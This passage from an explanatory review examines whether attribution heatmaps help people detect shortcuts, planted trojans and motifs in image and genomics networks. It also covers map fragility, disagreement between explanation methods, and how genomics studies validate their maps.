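The maps marked the tag for both the faulty and the normal networks. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was even closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. An engineer who saw relevance on the tag could therefore easily mistake a normal network for a faulty one. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, and a normal network may respond to the tag without changing its answer. All four methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

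An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have no images that contain it. On ordinary hand X-rays, without the tag, the maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The engineer, however, has only one network and can't make this comparison. Even if they could, a difference between the maps wouldn't identify a tag that isn't in the image.

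Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Not warned, normal network | Not warned, faulty network | Warned, normal network | Warned, faulty network |
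|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty network. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has defined in advance, such as a tag, so users largely don't have to look for the tag themselves. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were ineffective. That seems slightly harsh, because people with heatmaps, though they didn't reject the faulty network, rated it a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations did not.

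*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to this work and argues that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the shortcut beforehand. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and does not show whether a person would notice what the score detects.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong answer, in two image networks. One trigger was a 64-by-64-pixel smiley face that made ResNet-50 label almost any photograph a bullfrog. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers, which made the task easier because the images contained the cause of the fault. They measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position.

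Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat a simple edge detector. It covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

Correlation with the whole patch is a strict test, though. If a map put equal relevance on a tenth of the patch's pixels and none anywhere else, a person would find the trigger at once, but the correlation would be only 0.30. Positive and negative scores inside the patch would cancel out and lower it further. But Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

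In the textbook experiment with the white marker, the gradient map found the marker in 96% of marked pictures and GradCAM in all of them. That network had one very strong shortcut in a fixed place, and the experimenters knew where to look. Together, these tests suggest that a heatmap can help someone confirm a visible shortcut they already suspect, provided they also check a network known not to use it. There is much weaker evidence that heatmaps help people discover a shortcut they don't suspect.

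### Maps that change while the prediction does not

A map is also hard to trust if a trivial change to the input produces a different one. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou drew attention to this problem in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019). Later work, including *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, treats it as established that someone can manipulate a gradient-based map without changing the predicted class.

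A function of two inputs is enough to produce the effect. The function f(x) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs the larger of its two inputs. At x₁ = 1.00 and x₂ = 0.99, the output is 1.00 and the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Swapping the two values leaves the output at 1.00 but moves all the relevance to x₂. Both maps are correct, but neither is evidence that the input with zero relevance hardly matters.

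*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a limit on such changes for a single smooth neuron, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H the activation function:

‖R(x′) − R(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Here R is the gradient map and H″ is the curvature of the activation function, or how quickly its slope changes. Small weights and low curvature therefore keep the map stable. A ReLU's curvature has no upper limit, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

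Cleaner maps can be more stable by one measure and less stable by another. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74 and made them more stable when the researchers added noise to the pictures. But the maps changed more for a given change in the network's output scores. This measure, where lower is better, rose from 11.0 to 13.1. Blurring the network's inner activations during adversarial training reduced it to 11.8, still slightly worse than the ordinary network's 11.0.

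The 65 students who rated these maps preferred the cleaner ones. Their average trust in the classification was 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring as well. Yet on CIFAR-10, one of the two sets of pictures they saw, the ordinary network was right 90.9% of the time and the adversarially trained one 80.5%. Someone who chose between these two networks by how trustworthy their maps looked would therefore pick the one that makes about twice as many errors on ordinary pictures. However, the students were not judging overall accuracy, and the adversarially trained network coped far better with deliberately altered images.

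### When methods disagree

An engineer who distrusts one heatmap might compute a second with another method, but the two may conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers argue that people in this position have little concrete evidence about which explanation to believe, and call for evaluation measures that distinguish reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

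Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, measured how much explanation methods disagree in genomics. They adapted three large networks pretrained on DNA to predict where each of five proteins binds, then scored every base with five methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and in silico mutagenesis. Averaged over networks and proteins, the rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly negative.

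Rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement when maps are dense, because most of the ranks belong to bases that don't matter. If two methods chose the same 20 top bases out of 1,000 and ranked the other 980 independently, their correlation would be only about 0.06. The overlap between the top 20 bases is more informative. For the best-matched pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the number of bases that both methods chose divided by the number that at least one chose was 0.494. The two methods therefore shared about 13 of their top 20 bases, which would still leave a reader unsure about a third of them.

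Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are right either, because two methods can amount to the same calculation, as LRP-0 and gradient times input do in a ReLU network without biases. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods part of the training objective. Greater agreement after such training might mean that the network has become simpler and easier to explain, but it can't show that the methods were right about the original network.

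### Accurate models with unreadable maps

A model can make excellent predictions and still have an unclear map. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, tested this on synthetic DNA, where they knew which bases mattered. They compared ways of regularising a network, which means restricting its training so that it doesn't fit accidental details. Better predictions on new sequences did not imply better gradient maps. Ordinary regularisation, when carefully tuned, could improve both about as well as more sophisticated techniques.

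Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, extended this to 327 networks, all with high accuracy on sequences of 200 bases. For each network, they divided the average score on the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means that the worst false peaks are taller than the typical motif base. These are five of the 26 set-ups they report, with accuracy given as the chance of ranking a random positive sequence above a random negative one:

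| Training | First-layer activation | Batch normalisation | Accuracy | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to inputs | Exponential | Yes | 0.981 | 2.98 |
| Noise added to inputs | ReLU | No | 0.982 | 0.94 |
| Standard | Exponential | Yes | 0.974 | 2.45 |
| Standard | ReLU | No | 0.974 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | No | 0.973 | 0.47 |

The first two have almost the same accuracy, but the ratio is three times as high for the first. Adversarial training, which reduces noise in heatmaps of photographs, had the lowest ratio here.

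Majdandzic and colleagues suspect that flexible networks fit accidental details of the training data in a way that hardly affects predictions but disturbs the gradient. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. This ripple might dominate a gradient map even though it would not show up in an accuracy test.

With a real genome, nobody can calculate the signal-to-noise ratio, so Majdandzic and colleagues propose choosing the network whose maps are most consistent across sequences. Real motifs should recur, and random noise should not. Their simpler measure collects the six-base strings found in the highest-scoring tenth of positions and compares their frequencies with those in the sequences as a whole:

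D = Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) is the frequency of string s among the high-scoring positions, and q(s) is its frequency overall. If the peaks fall at random, the two are nearly equal and D is close to zero. A second measure tests for recurring patterns in the scores themselves, after averaging the scores over three neighbouring positions.

Across the 26 set-ups, the correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.38 for the first measure and 0.83 for the second. Much of the second correlation comes from the difference between exponential and ReLU networks. It is only 0.11 among the 13 ReLU set-ups and 0.64 among the 13 exponential ones. These are correlations between averages, so individual networks may behave differently, but they suggest that the second measure is more useful for rejecting a bad type of network than for ranking similar ones.

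Even a perfect measure of consistency would show only that the peaks aren't random. If every training sequence from one laboratory contained the same irrelevant stretch of DNA, a network that used it as a shortcut would have very consistent maps. Those maps would accurately show what the network used, but they would be useless for understanding the biology. A consistent map can also misrepresent the network, as happened with the normal networks whose maps put relevance on the hospital tag. Majdandzic and colleagues also mention that a network that has learned a few motifs well gets a higher consistency score than one that has learned many, so selecting for consistency could favour a network that has learned fewer motifs.

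### How genomics studies validate their maps

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed how researchers check such explanations. They searched for genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mention interpretability, found 3,575, and used a language model to extract the details from each. One team member checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted answers.

Of these studies, 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most of the rest used indirect evidence, such as laboratory maps of where proteins bind, or simplified synthetic data. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most papers presented one to three successful examples, typically without reporting whether others had failed.

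The survey's counting rules affect some of these findings, so a low count doesn't always indicate weak evidence. A paper that described an unexpected peak as a possible discovery counted as reporting no failure, even though the peak might really have been new. A paper that reported averages over thousands of sequences but showed no individual examples counted as having no successful instances.

A few good examples are weak evidence that an explanation method works. Suppose a method finds the true binding site in only 10% of sequences. A researcher who looks through 100 maps will find ten good ones on average, and has a 99.8% chance of finding at least three, which is as many as a typical paper prints.

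Zhou and colleagues estimated how often maps succeed by comparing them with experimentally supported binding sites. They took the motif-length stretch with the highest total relevance and measured how much it overlapped the binding site. On the most accurate of their three networks, the median overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, although they had chosen MAX as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in the vast majority of sequences, whichever method they used, though the network's predictions were still right about 87% of the time for SP1 and 85% for TBP.

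Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the composition of the DNA. SP1 tends to bind in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network can predict the binding of both fairly well from the proportions of the bases alone. If the network relies on composition, like the model that tells day from night by average brightness, the methods may not have failed, because a faithful map would spread relevance over the whole sequence instead of the motif. Their removal test fits this explanation. For SP1 and TBP, masking the highest-scoring bases first barely lowered the predicted probability for much of the test. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that no method found the features behind the prediction, but the prediction may not have depended on any small set of bases.

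### Checking a highlighted feature by changing it

A researcher can still use a noisy map as a list of suggestions and test each one by changing the input. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend this use, because a map shows the effects of single bases in one sequence and doesn't measure the effect of a whole motif.

When a researcher tests highlighted bases by changing them, noise in the map wastes time but doesn't make the results less credible, as long as the researcher knows how often a random base would pass the test. Suppose a base passes if changing it lowers the prediction by some set amount, and 5% of randomly chosen bases pass. Of 50 highlighted bases, two or three would pass even if the map were pure noise. If 20 pass, the map has been useful, even though it was wrong about the other 30.

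The test shows that the model's prediction for this sequence depends on the changed bases, given the replacement used, but not why. If the highlighted string is GGGCGG, replacing it with TTTATT destroys a possible motif but also lowers the share of G and C. Rearranging it to GCGGGG destroys the motif and keeps the composition. If the prediction falls after both changes, this suggests that the model relies on the motif, while a drop after only the first suggests that it relies on composition.

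The test also doesn't reveal what the map missed, because a researcher who changes only highlighted bases never tests the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend choosing laboratory targets from the whole range of scores, fixing the list before the experiment and reporting every result. For computational tests, they recommend comparing the effect of masking the top-ranked bases with that of masking random ones.

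The same procedure works for images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a study of lung images in which radiologists used heatmaps to judge whether a model focused on spurious features, such as arrows, image borders and the letters that mark left and right. The researchers then generated altered versions of the images with a different COVID-19 status to reveal both relevant and spurious features. The radiologists could recognise that an arrow is irrelevant to disease, but the heatmap doesn't provide that knowledge. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) takes a similar approach to finished image models and investigates whether acting on the regions marked as shortcuts changes the model's performance.

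Once someone suspects a particular shortcut, the heatmap matters less because they can test for the shortcut directly. Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty networks without an attribution method, by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many answers changed. A heatmap is most useful earlier, when it draws attention to a tag that nobody had thought of testing.
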